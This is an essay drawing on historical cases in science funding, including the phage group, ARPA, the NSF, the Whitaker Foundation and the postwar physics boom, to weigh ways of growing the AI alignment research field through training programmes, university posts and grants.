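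Many people think that the group passed on more than technique. Why Evolution Is True's *Happy birthday Max Delbrück* (2016), a blog post, traces many of the good traditions of molecular biology laboratories, and some of the bad ones, to the way Delbrück worked. He was famous for his bluntness, telling speakers that he did not believe a word of what they had said, or that theirs was the worst seminar he had ever heard. The first phage meeting, in 1947, attracted eight people, and from 1950 Cold Spring Harbor held one every year. A newcomer could watch the leading people in the field attack a result and learn which objections they took seriously. This seems a more plausible way to acquire research taste than the course, which mostly taught people how to do known experiments well.

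But a group can pass on its leader's mistakes in the same way. In lysogeny, a phage lies dormant inside a bacterium instead of killing it at once, and passes to the bacterium's descendants when it divides. *William C. Summers, The American Phage Group* (Arun, 2024) reviews a history by the molecular biologist William Summers, who concludes that the group excluded lysogeny because it interfered with the group's agenda. Lysogeny turned out to be very important for understanding how cells control their genes and how viruses can cause tumours. André Lwoff did the decisive work at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, which had its own tradition of studying lysogeny, begun by Eugène and Elisabeth Wollman. Lwoff had met the group in 1946, but the National Academy of Sciences notes that he never took the course.

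Delbrück was similarly dismissive of biochemistry. He thought biochemists could go on tracing reactions between small molecules for ever without learning how a gene copies itself. In the interview he defended this judgement but admitted he had been "glib and arrogant" about it. He was partly right about the biochemistry of the time, but molecular biology also needed chemists, who identified DNA as the genetic material and supplied many of the techniques the field came to rely on.

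Historians disagree about how much the group mattered. *The Molecular Revolution in Biology* (Olby, 1990) recounts an argument between Gunther Stent, a member of the group, and John Kendrew, who worked out the structure of a protein in Cambridge. Stent considered the group the main source of molecular biology. Kendrew replied that the British researchers who used X-rays to find the shapes of large molecules were a second source. The discovery of the double helix supports Kendrew, because James Watson came from the phage group and Francis Crick from the Cambridge laboratory. Olby thinks Kendrew's account is also incomplete, because it leaves out research on plant viruses, proteins and the chemistry of the cell.

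He also corrects the story that physicists modernised biology. Of the eleven founders whose training he lists, only Delbrück, Crick and Maurice Wilkins trained solely as physicists. The others came from chemistry, medicine, biology, or a mixture of physics and chemistry. He adds that, among the physicists, only those who immersed themselves in biology had a major influence. This qualifies the case for recruiting clever outsiders, but it supports the design of the course, which required three weeks of hands-on work.

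Money also helps explain the group's success. Creager (2010), in *The paradox of the phage group*, points out that charities fighting polio and cancer were funding virus research on a large scale before the federal government did. Ellis's project was nominally about cancer, and after a year his funder sent him back to studying tumours in mice. A polio charity supported Delbrück's laboratory when he returned to Caltech. With Delbrück's strong backing, it also gave Watson a fellowship after he lost his National Research Council one in 1952 for deciding to move from Copenhagen to Cambridge. In 1953 Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA. Delbrück, a senior scientist who knew Watson well, made a better decision than the people enforcing the terms of the award, but nobody keeps a record of how often such backing went to the wrong person.

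The phage group probably did teach newcomers to prefer simple systems, exact measurements and questions that an experiment could settle. The evidence that it taught them to choose good problems in general is much weaker, because the treaty, the standard methods and Delbrück's opinions settled many of those choices for them. This worked very well on problems that suited the approach, but people with different training found some things the group had ruled out.

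### The Sloan centres

By the early 1990s neuroscientists could record far more data than they could explain, and few knew enough mathematics to build good models. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation responded in 1994 by funding five centres for theoretical neurobiology, at Brandeis, Caltech, New York University, the Salk Institute and the University of California, San Francisco. The Swartz Foundation later joined as a partner and supported centres at other universities.

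The typical recruit was a postdoctoral researcher with a PhD in physics, mathematics, engineering or computer science, and little or no background in biology. The centre's scientists chose the recruits and placed them in experimental laboratories, usually for a few years. There, the recruits could see how noisy the measurements were, ask for a different experiment, and find out quickly when an elegant model assumed something that neurons don't do.

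Brandeis already had a good example in Larry Abbott, a particle physicist there who had begun to work with the biologist Eve Marder. She studied a circuit of about thirty neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. In 1993 they and their colleagues described the "dynamic clamp". An electrode measures the voltage of a living neuron, a computer calculates how much current an imaginary ion channel would carry at that voltage, and the electrode injects that current. This cycle repeats many times a second, so the neuron behaves as if it had the imaginary channel. The method would probably not have occurred to someone who had only read about neurons, or to an experimenter who never used equations.

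Tatyana Sharpee had the kind of career the centres hoped to make possible. She arrived in San Francisco with a doctorate in condensed-matter physics and developed a mathematical method for working out which features of a natural image make a visual neuron fire. She and the experimenters there applied it to recordings from the visual cortex of cats. She now runs a laboratory at the Salk Institute.

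The evidence for these centres is weaker than for the other two programmes. Abbott switched fields before the centres opened, and a few successful alumni don't show how the rest fared. Computational neuroscience was growing anyway as computers got cheaper, and a summer course at Woods Hole in Massachusetts had been teaching its methods since 1988. To judge the centres, someone would have to trace all the postdocs, including those who went back to physics or left for finance, and compare them with similar physicists who entered neuroscience by another route. Historians have written far less about these centres than about the phage group, and most of what we know comes from participants who stayed in the field.

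### Similar designs and missing failures

All three programmes took people who had already mastered something difficult, had active scientists decide whom to admit, and put newcomers next to experienced researchers and real equipment. They also grew slowly, and none tried to multiply a field tenfold in eight years. The phage course averaged about 13 students a year in its first decade, and the National Research Council needed three decades to support 196 physicists.

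The Council's fellows mostly went deeper into a subject they already knew, while phage students and Sloan postdocs often changed fields. Later studies of publication records have found that changing fields sets researchers back. Both retraining programmes reduced this setback by letting people use skills they already had. For example, Delbrück's phage students needed exponential functions from the first week.

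All three cases are here because people remember them, and failed programmes leave few histories. We therefore can't conclude from these cases that small, selective, hands-on programmes work. If 80% of successful programmes had these features, but 80% of failed ones did too, the features would not help a funder choose which new programme to support. To judge whether they matter, we need to know how common they were among the failures.

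Delbrück's course for undergraduates at Vanderbilt failed. Records of such failures are rare, and this one consists of a few sentences in an interview he gave more than thirty years later. He taught much the same subject as in his course at Cold Spring Harbor, but the Vanderbilt students lacked the mathematics they needed. This is a small piece of evidence for the admission test, but probably better than the whole list of distinguished alumni, because it compares a success with a failure.

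The sociologist Nicholas Mullins began his study of how scientific groups develop with the phage group, and later tried to apply his model to American sociology. Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* states that most such groups are not successful, and that success depends on having a research programme. It gives no count, and the claim about research programmes could be circular if people recognise a real one only after it has succeeded.

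In 1966 members and friends of the phage group published *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology*, a collection of essays in honour of Delbrück that became the standard account. Abir-Am (2022), in *Neeraja Sankaran, A Tale of Two Viruses*, calls it a "winner take all" collection that made American phage research appear to start from scratch. It obscured the Wollmans, the Australian Frank Burnet, and Martin Schlesinger, a refugee in London who had pioneered the chemistry of phages before he took his own life. Olby makes a similar complaint about histories of science that omit theories researchers later rejected. Anyone who reads only the celebratory account will overestimate what the programme added, because it leaves out much of the earlier work.

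A fairer test would start with a list of programmes drawn up before anyone knew the results. One possibility is the Social Science Research Council's fellowships, which began in 1925, were modelled on those of the National Research Council and were also funded with Rockefeller money. They had supported 246 people by 1939. A historian could trace these fellows and see whether the same design did as much for economics and sociology as people say it did for physics. If it didn't, the state of physics in the 1920s would explain more of the physics fellowships' success.

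### Retraining for alignment

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is the closest alignment counterpart to the phage course. Recent rounds have each brought roughly thirty people to London for four or five weeks. Applicants take a coding test and need some mathematics, but don't need experience in alignment research. Participants work through programming exercises, usually in pairs, with teaching assistants available to help. They build and train neural networks, examine the inner workings of a small language model to see how it produces its output, study reinforcement learning, and write evaluations of a model's behaviour. They finish with a short project of their own. ARENA grew out of earlier bootcamps, particularly one that Redwood Research ran in Berkeley, and it publishes its exercises so people can work through them at home.

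Like Delbrück's phage course, ARENA has a test, runs full-time and requires participants to do the experiments themselves. Its coding exercises give feedback even faster than experiments on bacteria. ARENA takes more than twice as many people at a time as the early phage courses did, and other groups can copy it because the materials are free. Cold Spring Harbor's format was also easy to copy. According to *Ten Years of the Synthetic Biology Summer Course*, the laboratory now offers 30 advanced courses.

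The main difference is what happens after the course. Phage students could stay for the summer among the people trying to solve the field's central problems, and come back for the annual meetings. ARENA's participants get some of this contact because they share an office with safety organisations, but most then have to compete with other course graduates for a mentor or a job. A bootcamp can relieve mentors of teaching basic skills, but it can't replace the months of criticism that follow, and if it sends more people to the same few mentors, people will wait longer for one.

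Alignment researchers have something like the phage treaty. Many of them study the same few openly available models so they can check and extend one another's results. Margaretten's warning applies here too. Small models are popular partly because they are easy to work with, and what researchers learn from them may not hold for the systems that worry them. A bigger problem is that alignment researchers have no simple measure of whether a technique will keep a much more capable system honest, whereas the phage group could settle many of its disputes by counting plaques. Newcomers to alignment therefore depend more on the judgement of senior people, who disagree with one another.

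The PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) fellowship is the closest equivalent to a Sloan centre for scientists further on in their careers. It pairs researchers from fields such as physics, neuroscience, biology and economics, many with doctorates, with an alignment mentor for about three months. Other organisations advise mid-career professionals on moving into alignment, and some funders pay for a period of independent study.

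Three months is short compared with the years a Sloan postdoc spent in a laboratory. It may be enough for a physicist to write a paper applying familiar mathematics to neural networks, but not enough to find out which questions alignment researchers have already tried to answer that way. Fellows may also just relabel their existing work in alignment terms and otherwise carry on as before. Olby's remark about the physicists who immersed themselves in biology suggests checking whether fellows are still asking the same questions two years later as before they came.

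Mid-career recruits who do make the change could be unusually valuable because they might be ready to mentor others years before a new graduate would be. They have already managed projects, supervised students and seen ideas fail. In the earlier model of supervision, bringing in experienced scientists was one of the few ways to increase the number of mentors quickly. They would still have to learn the field before teaching it, which takes time from existing mentors.

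## Historical cases: new university departments

Fellowships and retraining courses depend on others to employ the people they train. The National Research Council's physicists could go back to physics departments, but a younger field may have no departments of its own, so funders have sometimes paid universities to create them. A new professorship eases both shortages in the supervision model by adding a supervisor and a job for trainees to aim for. But adding professorships expands a field slowly. By the earlier estimate, an American engineering professor trains about eight PhDs in twenty years, and a new hire needs five or six years to graduate a first student.

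### ARPA's few strong groups

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Defense Department, helped build two academic fields in the 1960s. In 1960 it began paying universities to run interdisciplinary laboratories for research on materials, which physicists, chemists and metallurgists had mostly studied in separate departments. About a dozen universities soon had one. ARPA committed money several years ahead, so a laboratory could hire people and buy equipment without worrying about next year's budget. The contracts paid for space, graduate students, and expensive shared instruments such as electron microscopes, and a local director decided which projects to support. In 1972 the laboratories passed to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government agency that funds basic research in American universities.

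ARPA opened its computing office in 1962 under J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people to work with computers directly instead of handing in punched cards and waiting for a printout. In 1963 he gave MIT about $2 million to start Project MAC, which developed ways for many people to use one computer at once. He and his successors also supported large groups at Carnegie and Stanford for many years. Few universities had a computer science department when the office opened, and Carnegie and Stanford both set one up in 1965.

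Licklider chose whom to fund by visiting groups and talking to people whose judgement he trusted, rather than by sending proposals out for review as the NSF did. He put most of the money into a few places. Later managers did much the same, and every year they brought the group heads together to present their work and criticise one another's. The groups did much of the early research on artificial intelligence, computer graphics and networks, and many of their students became professors elsewhere.

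Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy had started an AI group at MIT before ARPA's office existed, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were already leading researchers at Carnegie. ARPA never gave comparable sums to ordinary groups, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the money and how much from the people who received it. The case is therefore limited evidence that a funder should find a few excellent groups and leave them alone. The method also needs managers with very good research taste, and a field with a shortage of senior researchers would have to take such people away from research and supervision.

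Because the field was concentrated in a few groups, it depended on a few people's opinions. In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published an influential critique of simple neural networks. Research on neural networks, which are now the basis of almost all AI, dwindled during the 1970s, though historians disagree about how far the book was responsible. The groups also depended on one funder, ARPA. When Congress and ARPA's managers began to insist on military usefulness around 1970, AI researchers had few other sources of money on that scale.

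### The NSF's second rank

The National Science Foundation (NSF) thought the country had too few first-rate science departments, and in March 1964 it announced a Science Development programme to create more. Physics Today's *NSF Science Development grants* (1965) quotes its aim of helping "already good institutions move forward rapidly". The NSF looked for enough existing strength to build on and evidence that the university could afford to keep up any improvement after the grant. It expected to pay for the first three years of a five-year plan, and perhaps for the other two. In the first three months, about 165 colleges and universities came to discuss their plans. Nearly all ranked hiring professors first, followed by stipends that would attract good graduate students and spare them from working their way through their degrees.

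The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, later described how the NSF divided the money. Between 1965 and 1972, about thirty universities shared $177 million in grants for broad improvement, mostly $3 million to $7 million each. Another eleven applied but seemed too weak overall, so the NSF supported one or two of their departments instead. From 1967 it also gave smaller grants to departments at 62 institutions. It left out universities that already had outstanding science.

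*Science development* (Drew, 1975) evaluated the programme for the National Board on Graduate Education. It examined whether departments with grants had changed more than others, a comparison that was never made for ARPA's computing office. The indicators of quality were the number of professors and their movements between universities, how much they published, the number and quality of graduate students, PhDs awarded, and where the department's people found postdoctoral work. According to GAO's summary, the grants increased research capacity, and first-year graduate students got better. But receiving a grant had little to do with growth in graduate enrolment, and the gain in PhDs was small.

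These results suggest that the departments used the money mainly to compete for better people. The NSF wanted this, but it doesn't necessarily improve American science. If a strong student or professor chose a funded department over an equally good one elsewhere, one university gained what another lost. Some of the indicators also come close to measuring spending, since a university that receives $5 million to hire professors will have more professors. And the NSF chose universities that it expected to improve, so even a comparison with unfunded ones probably overstates the programme's effect.

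The NSF also aimed to spread good science around the country. Drew concluded that the programme had largely done so, but that this conflicted with building up the most promising universities, many of which were in regions that already had excellent ones. The overall distribution of federal research money changed little, according to GAO's figures. Each year's top twenty universities received 47% of the total in 1964 and 40% in 1974. The 1964 group's share fell by about nine percentage points, but over a quarter of this fall came from MIT's separation from a large defence laboratory in 1973. A separate GAO study, *University Funding*, found that the top hundred received 88% of the money in 1967 and 86% in 1984.

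Individual universities could still rise quickly. The University of California, San Diego, which had grown out of an oceanography institute and taught only graduate students at first, went from 37th to 5th in federal research funding in ten years. Boston University went from 83rd to 50th. Administrators and researchers at four fast-rising universities attributed the rise to the recruitment of outstanding researchers, a committed administration, local support, and federal development programmes.

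### What improved departments did

The longer-term evidence comes from GAO's *University Funding* (1986). The auditors picked five departments in the American South-east and Texas whose reputation among scientists had risen sharply between a 1969 national survey and another published in 1982. They had considered measuring the quality and productivity of research directly, but decided the available techniques weren't good enough. Reputation is a reasonable substitute, although it tends to lag behind the work and may depend on the fame of the rest of the university.

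Two of the five had received Science Development grants. The physics department at the University of Texas at Austin used its 1966 grant to hire junior and senior people, and to bring in new PhDs for two years to learn to teach and do research. It had 25 professors in 1965, 40 in 1968 and 65 by the mid-1980s, including two Nobel laureates. Graduate enrolment rose from 100 to more than 250 over the same two decades, so the number of students per professor, a crude measure of how much supervision they got, stayed at about four.

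The other was the botany department at the University of Georgia, which got $972,000 of the university's $6 million grant. The department grew from 15 professors to more than 20, and the state paid most of the cost of a new building. Its federal research income rose from $41,000 in 1965 to almost $1.7 million in 1984, largely through ordinary grants to individual researchers. University officials thought the development grant had started the improvement and the research grants had sustained it.

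The remaining three departments improved without Science Development money. Emory University put about $620,000 of its own into microbiology, physiology at the University of Alabama in Birmingham started with state money, and chemical engineering at Georgia Tech raised much of what it needed from industry. Each department had appointed a new head in 1978 or 1979. Georgia Tech decided to recruit professors before building up graduate enrolment, and aimed for four or five students per professor. It hired 11 professors, and enrolment rose from 12 to about 100. Alignment programmes with large applicant pools are more tempted to take on trainees before recruiting mentors, because trainees are much easier to find.

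All five departments needed some money to start with, but GAO had selected them because they improved. It didn't look for departments that got similar sums and stayed mediocre. The Texas officials were enthusiastic about their grant, but they said that if a university hires professors with temporary money and can't pay them when it runs out, it has to cut posts and ends up where it began.

### Biomedical engineering

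The Whitaker Foundation dealt with this problem by choosing a closing date well in advance. It used a bequest from the engineer Uncas Whitaker mainly to establish biomedical engineering. In 1991 its governing committee decided to spend everything by 2006. According to The Scientist's *Whitaker Uses Endowment to Advance Healing*, annual spending rose from $14 million to between $60 million and $70 million. In all, the foundation put more than $710 million into the field.

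It gave fellowships to more than 400 graduate students and research grants to nearly 1,500 professors starting their careers. It also made larger awards to universities that wanted to create a department or greatly improve one. The University of Michigan's *$3 million for biomedical engineering department, research center* announced one such award and noted that only eight universities had won one since 1989. Boston University's award paid for 12 new full-time professors and for graduate courses that taught engineers the basics of biology and physiology, according to the B.U. Bridge (2003). If each of those 12 professors trained eight PhDs over a career, they would train 96 in total.

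The foundation chose among universities by having reviewers assess their plans. Its president praised the "thoughtful and credible plan" that Boston University (2001) had submitted. This method resembles the NSF's and has the same weakness, since a good plan may reflect skill at writing plans rather than readiness to use the money.

The number of biomedical engineering departments almost tripled in the Whitaker Foundation's last ten years, to nearly 75. They grew by about 11% a year, less than half the recent rate in alignment. Purdue University's *Purdue BME Receives Special $5M Award from Whitaker Foundation* (2003) says the foundation's awards enabled 38 universities to set up departments, while the Washington Examiner's *Scientists lose funding opportunities with closing of Whitaker Foundation* gives 30. By either count, the foundation helped start a large share of the new departments.

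The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Biomedical engineering willed into existence* gives the foundation most of the credit. I would be more cautious, because other factors also encouraged the field's growth. Students wanted the subject, medical technology was growing, and Congress doubled the National Institutes of Health's budget between 1998 and 2003. Some universities would have opened a department anyway, probably those with the best plans. Michigan, for example, already had a bioengineering programme, run by a professor of electrical engineering. A new department can also be partly relabelling, when professors move to a new building and continue the same research, so Boston's 12 extra posts are better evidence of growth than a department's new name.

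Neither figure is strong evidence of research quality. The early-career grants are a better way to study it, since Whitaker must have turned down many applicants who were almost as good as the winners. If its records survive, someone could compare what the two groups published, whether they stayed in the field and how many students they trained.

Whitaker's closure ended the grants that had helped new professors get started, and some researchers feared it would leave a "gaping financial hole". But universities had taken on the salaries of many people whom Whitaker had helped to hire, and government agencies could fund their projects. An alignment funder that expects to spend most of its money within a few years could copy this approach, provided universities agree from the start to keep the posts.

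### When the jobs are unattractive

Luke Muehlhauser studied eight attempts to build up young fields for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of alignment research. In its summary, Open Philanthropy reported that people had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as fellowships, conferences, professorships and research centres, and that these often worked. This is encouraging, but a funder can't estimate how often these methods work from eight cases that one person selected.

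*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) includes American geriatrics, which contrasts with biomedical engineering. The John A. Hartford Foundation made the health of older people its main concern in the early 1980s, and paid for training, academic careers and centres of excellence in medical schools. Geriatrics became a recognised specialty with its own research, but the number of certified geriatricians fell from about 10,300 in 2000 to 7,400 in 2022, while the older population grew by more than half.

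Part of the fall is an artefact, because early on doctors could get the certificate without a fellowship, and many later let it lapse. The larger problem is that geriatricians train for longer than general physicians and usually earn less, since Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, pays poorly for long consultations. Hartford could pay for professors and courses but couldn't change what geriatricians earned. Without the foundation, geriatrics might have done even worse. But a field can have good academic centres and still fail to attract enough people if the jobs outside them are unappealing.

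### When industry hires the teachers

Computer science had the opposite problem around 1980. Students wanted to study it, but industry wanted to hire their professors as well as the graduates. The table shows American degrees in computer and information sciences, from federal education statistics.

| Academic year | Bachelor's degrees | PhDs | Bachelor's degrees per PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–76 | 5,700 | 244 | 23 |
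| 1980–81 | 15,100 | 252 | 60 |
| 1985–86 | 42,000 | 344 | 122 |
| 1990–91 | 25,000 | 676 | 37 |

In five years the number of bachelor's degrees nearly tripled, while the number of PhDs hardly changed. Universities had to compete with companies for the 250 or so new PhDs, many of whom preferred the salaries and computers that companies offered. The professors who remained had larger classes and less time for research, which gave them more reason to leave. In a 1981 article titled "Eating Our Seed Corn", Peter Denning, then president of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), compared this to eating the grain set aside for next year's planting.

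Equipment was a large part of the complaint. In November 1978 the NSF held a workshop on the problem, after asking every American department that awarded computer science doctorates for comments. Bell, Galler and colleagues wrote up the conclusions in *Rejuvenating experimental computer science*, which became known as the Feldman report after one of its editors. They argued that most universities could no longer afford the machines and technical staff needed to build and test new systems, so researchers who wanted to do this work were going to industry. Ivan Sutherland of Caltech, who co-wrote the report, had run ARPA's computing office in the mid-1960s. The groups ARPA favoured had suffered less than other departments because they had good machines.

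The NSF responded with money for research and equipment. *What is experimental computer science*, Denning's October 1980 letter to ACM members, listed new programmes for experimental research centres, for new researchers, and for joint work between universities and industry. Some companies offered departments modest grants and discounts on equipment. None of this could match industry salaries, but it addressed the reason some people gave for leaving, and a professor who enjoys research may accept lower pay if the laboratory is good enough.

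Denning also noticed that experts disagreed about what counted as experimental computer science. This matters when a funder offers money for it, because people then have a reason to call whatever they were already doing experimental. Denning (1981), in *Performance Evaluation*, held up one branch of the field as a model. Its researchers used mathematics to predict how fast a computer system would run, then measured a real system to test the prediction. A funder can check for that more easily than it can judge whether proposed work is "experimental".

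The crisis eased in the second half of the 1980s, when PhD output rose and the number of bachelor's degrees fell by about 40%. It is hard to say how much the NSF's money helped. PhDs take years, so some of the increase by 1991 could well have come from the programmes of the early 1980s, but students also had their own good reasons to enter a booming field. Universities caught up partly because they had fewer undergraduates to teach, since many departments had restricted admission to the major and students had begun to lose interest.

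### Concentrating money or spreading it

ARPA's concentrated support had the most impressive results, but the evidence that its method caused them is the weakest. The NSF's wider programme was properly evaluated and had moderate results. This difference doesn't show that ARPA's method was better, because the NSF deliberately excluded the kind of university that ARPA preferred.

The best choice probably depends on where supervisors have time to spare. If the professors in a leading group already have as many students as they can train, more money will lead to larger groups and less supervision for each student. It may do more good in a department with two or three able people who can't afford students or equipment. Funding departments without such people would bring back the shortage of supervision that Pritchett described in 1910. The NSF's requirement of existing strength and Georgia Tech's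 decision to hire professors first were both sensible guards against this.

Concentrating researchers in large groups also suits a field whose members worry about losing their shared understanding, because newcomers can learn from several experienced people and hear them argue. Twenty isolated professors would each have to teach all of that understanding alone. But spreading researchers more widely gives unpopular approaches somewhere to survive, as the Pasteur Institute did for research on dormant viruses that the phage group had ignored. A middle course would be to fund perhaps ten departments, each with enough people to train newcomers well, and to choose some that disagree with one another.

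The form of the grant matters too. GAO also interviewed scientists in five fields, some at research centres with long-term core funding and others in departments that relied on grants for individual projects. Of the scientists with centre grants, 26 out of 32 had proposed research in new areas, compared with 14 out of 33 with project grants. The centre scientists attributed this to their more stable support. They may also have been more adventurous to begin with, as GAO could not assign grants at random. Still, researchers who have to win a new grant every two years have an obvious reason to stick to problems that reviewers already like.

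### Alignment in universities

Most university alignment groups consist of one or two professors and their students. The best-known early one is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell set up in 2016 with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. MIT, New York University, Toronto and several other universities have also had groups. Many more professors could supervise alignment research if they chose to, and much of the recent growth in safety papers has come from outside the field's dedicated organisations.

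Most of the new money is for projects. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million from several governments, companies and charities. The project offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million and access to computing power. By February 2026 contributions from OpenAI, Microsoft and others had raised the fund to £27 million, and the institute had chosen about 60 projects in eight countries.

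These grants can quickly bring in established researchers from mathematics, economics or computer science who would never apply for a fellowship, and some of them can supervise students at once. A grant in the middle of the Alignment Project's range would pay for a couple of researchers for a few years. But it doesn't create a permanent post, and a professor can return to other subjects when the grant ends. The universities that GAO visited used project grants to sustain departments they had already built up by hiring. Alignment has plenty of money for project grants but rather little for hiring new professors.

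Industry salaries make those professors hard to recruit and keep. In 2025 Anthropic advertised interpretability research posts at $315,000 to $560,000 a year. An American assistant professor of computer science typically earns well under half of the lower figure for nine months' work. The gap begins during the PhD. For its 2026 fellowships, Anthropic offered people in the UK £2,310 a week, while the minimum stipend for a publicly funded British PhD student in 2025–26 was £20,780 a year. A fellow would receive that much in nine weeks, though the student's stipend is tax-free.

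The comparison with 1980 is inexact. Denning's computer scientists mostly stopped teaching when they left universities, but a professor who moves to an AI company can continue to do alignment research and train people. Samuel Bowman started an alignment group at New York University in 2022, then went on leave to work on alignment at Anthropic. Company researchers mentor many MATS fellows, and they can study models that universities can't afford to train.

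Even so, a short fellowship doesn't replace a doctorate, and companies can withdraw mentors when a product deadline approaches. Their researchers may also be reluctant to take on questions that embarrass their employer. If funders want universities to provide the slower training, the experience of 1980 suggests spending on computing power and engineers as well as on students, because these are easier for universities to match than salaries. Funders could also follow Whitaker's example and pay the first few years of a professor's salary if the university promises to pay the rest. A funder could try this with ten posts and check after five years how many of the professors remained and how many students each was supervising.

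## Historical cases: funding surges and their aftermath

The Whitaker Foundation spread its spending over fifteen years and told universities well in advance when it would stop. Governments have sometimes expanded a science much faster and then stopped with little warning. American physics after 1945, American medical research after 1998 and nanotechnology after 2000 all received money faster than they could train people to use it.

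### The physics boom

Kaiser's *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (2012) calculated that the annual number of new American physics PhDs doubled about every 13 years between 1890 and 1941, and every 1.7 years, or by about 50% a year, from 1945 to 1951. By the mid-1950s American universities were producing as many physics PhDs in two years as they had between 1861 and 1929. Veterans were returning to university with government support, and the armed forces wanted physicists. Kaiser's lecture slides, *Cold War Classroom* (2020), put the military's share of funding for academic physics research at 96% in 1949 and 98% in 1954.

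A second push followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957. Nicholas DeWitt, a Russian émigré at Harvard, had reported that the Soviet Union was producing two to three times as many graduates in science and engineering as the United States. He warned at length that many of the Soviet graduates were correspondence students with no laboratory training. The ratio also held only for engineering, agriculture and health combined, with science and mathematics excluded. In physics, his tables showed the United States ahead by two to one. Newspapers, officials and physicists repeated the headline figure anyway. Hans Bethe, a former president of the American Physical Society, used it in speeches without knowing where it came from.

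In 1958 Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for about 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year. At the time, American universities awarded only about 2,500 PhDs a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined. The number of universities awarding physics PhDs rose from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970.

The number of new PhDs peaked in 1971 and had fallen by 47% by 1980. The Defense Department had begun to doubt that campus research was worth the money, the government had stopped exempting graduate students from the draft, and Congress was cutting spending on both defence and education. The American Institute of Physics' placement service registered 1,053 physicists looking for work in 1971 and had 53 jobs to offer them.

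Kaiser compares this to a speculative bubble, in which excitement attracts investment and the investment creates more excitement. The comparison fits what happened to DeWitt's ratio, but it explains the boom better than the bust. History PhDs fell by 39% in the same period, even though there had been no panic about a shortage of historians after Sputnik. Much of the fall in physics was probably part of a wider decline, which hit physics hardest because it depended heavily on one customer.

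### What larger classes did to teaching

Quantum mechanics predicts only the probability of each possible result of a measurement, and physicists have argued since the 1920s about what this implies about the world. In the 1930s Robert Oppenheimer taught the subject at Berkeley to about two dozen students at a time, and these questions took up nearly a fifth of his lecture notes. By the mid-1950s the equivalent course typically had 40 to 60 students at a large university, and more than 100 at Berkeley and MIT.

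In *Quantum Legacies*, Kaiser (2020) compared lecture notes from graduate courses of the 1950s and early 1960s and found that classes three times as large spent about a fifth as much of their time on the conceptual puzzles. He estimated class sizes from the number of PhDs the department awarded four and five years later, and the estimates matched actual enrolments where records survived. He cites notes from only about nine courses, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much, but he found the same shift away from these puzzles in exams and textbooks.

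Caltech students kept shared notebooks of what examiners had asked them. In the 1930s, the examiners asked about the physical meaning of the equations. In 1953, a student complained that the time he had spent on "paradoxes and queer logical points" had been useless, because the examiners asked for standard calculations. Kaiser and his assistants also copied out every problem in the 33 textbooks that American physicists published for first-year graduate students between 1949 and 1979. Only about 10% of the 6,261 problems required students to explain something in words rather than calculate it.

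Calculations are much quicker to mark than essays, so a department with more students has a reason to prefer them. But there are other possible explanations. The war had taught many physicists to value quick practical results. Quantum mechanics was also getting older, and textbooks in any science tend to turn old controversies into routine methods. Politics affected the choice of textbook too. David Bohm, who wrote the main American textbook that discussed interpretation at length, lost his post at Princeton and left the country after he refused to name names to a congressional committee. The standard textbook became Leonard Schiff's, which reached the central equation on page 21, compared with page 191 in Bohm's.

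Lothar Nordheim's course at Duke University is some evidence against the wartime explanation. He had directed the physics division at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory and soon left Duke to work on the hydrogen bomb, so he was as practical as any of his colleagues. Yet in 1950, with a class of a dozen, he began the course with how the theory changes the idea of cause and effect. He is only one teacher, though, and perhaps he liked philosophy.

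The reversal after 1970 is more persuasive evidence that class size mattered, because the theory's increasing age can't explain it. Stanford's physics department admitted 37 graduate students in 1969 and 16 in 1972. In 1972, 40% of its exam problems included short-answer or essay questions, nearly double the proportion of the previous decade. New textbooks included long lists of discussion questions. Textbooks in Britain and the Soviet Union, where enrolments had also surged, followed the American pattern. France, West Germany and Austria had no such surge, and authors there kept writing long chapters on interpretation. Students' interests also changed around 1970, so class size may not explain the whole reversal, but no other single explanation fits both the timing and the differences between countries.

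None of this shows that the research got worse. Kaiser denies that teaching was "dumbed down", because later editions of Schiff's book gave beginners problems that would have stumped leading physicists ten or twenty years earlier. American physics was also very successful in these decades. The drawback was that fewer people thought about certain questions, at least one of which turned out to matter. In 1964 John Bell proved that experiments could test some of the old puzzles. John Clauser ran the first such test at Berkeley in 1972, had trouble finding an academic post, and shared a Nobel Prize for the work fifty years later. Quantum cryptography now uses the effects he measured.

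The number of students could also affect what their professors worked on. In the early 1950s, Berkeley had more than 200 graduate students in physics. It let a young theorist go because his work was too abstruse to break into thesis projects, although the head of department thought his research and teaching more than adequate. The department wanted subjects that were not trivial but also not "unduly difficult or too time-consuming". Mentors in a twelve-week alignment fellowship need the same kind of project. If they supervise fellows year after year, their own research may drift towards problems that a newcomer can finish in three months.

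Good papers also became harder to find. The *Physical Review*, the main American journal, published fewer than 5,000 pages in 1951 and more than 30,000 in 1974. Its editor, Samuel Goudsmit, advised subscribers to tear out the articles they wanted and throw the rest away. He compared his office to a supermarket, where "lots of things are just done by routine rather than by human judgment". In 1960 the American Institute of Physics timed 36 graduate students as they searched for papers in different indexes, because it worried that newcomers could no longer find what they needed in the literature. Alignment researchers have better search tools, but newcomers can't use them to learn which of thirty similar papers the experts believe.

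### Doubling the NIH budget

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds most academic medical research in the United States. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress raised its budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion. After inflation, the increase was about 70%, from $22 billion to $38 billion in the 2020 dollars that *Doubling Down* uses. The budget then stayed roughly flat before inflation, and by 2007 it was worth 7% to 11% less than in 2004, depending on the price index.

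The standard NIH grant, the R01, usually decides whether a scientist can run a laboratory. The table gives figures for R01s and their equivalents from Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*

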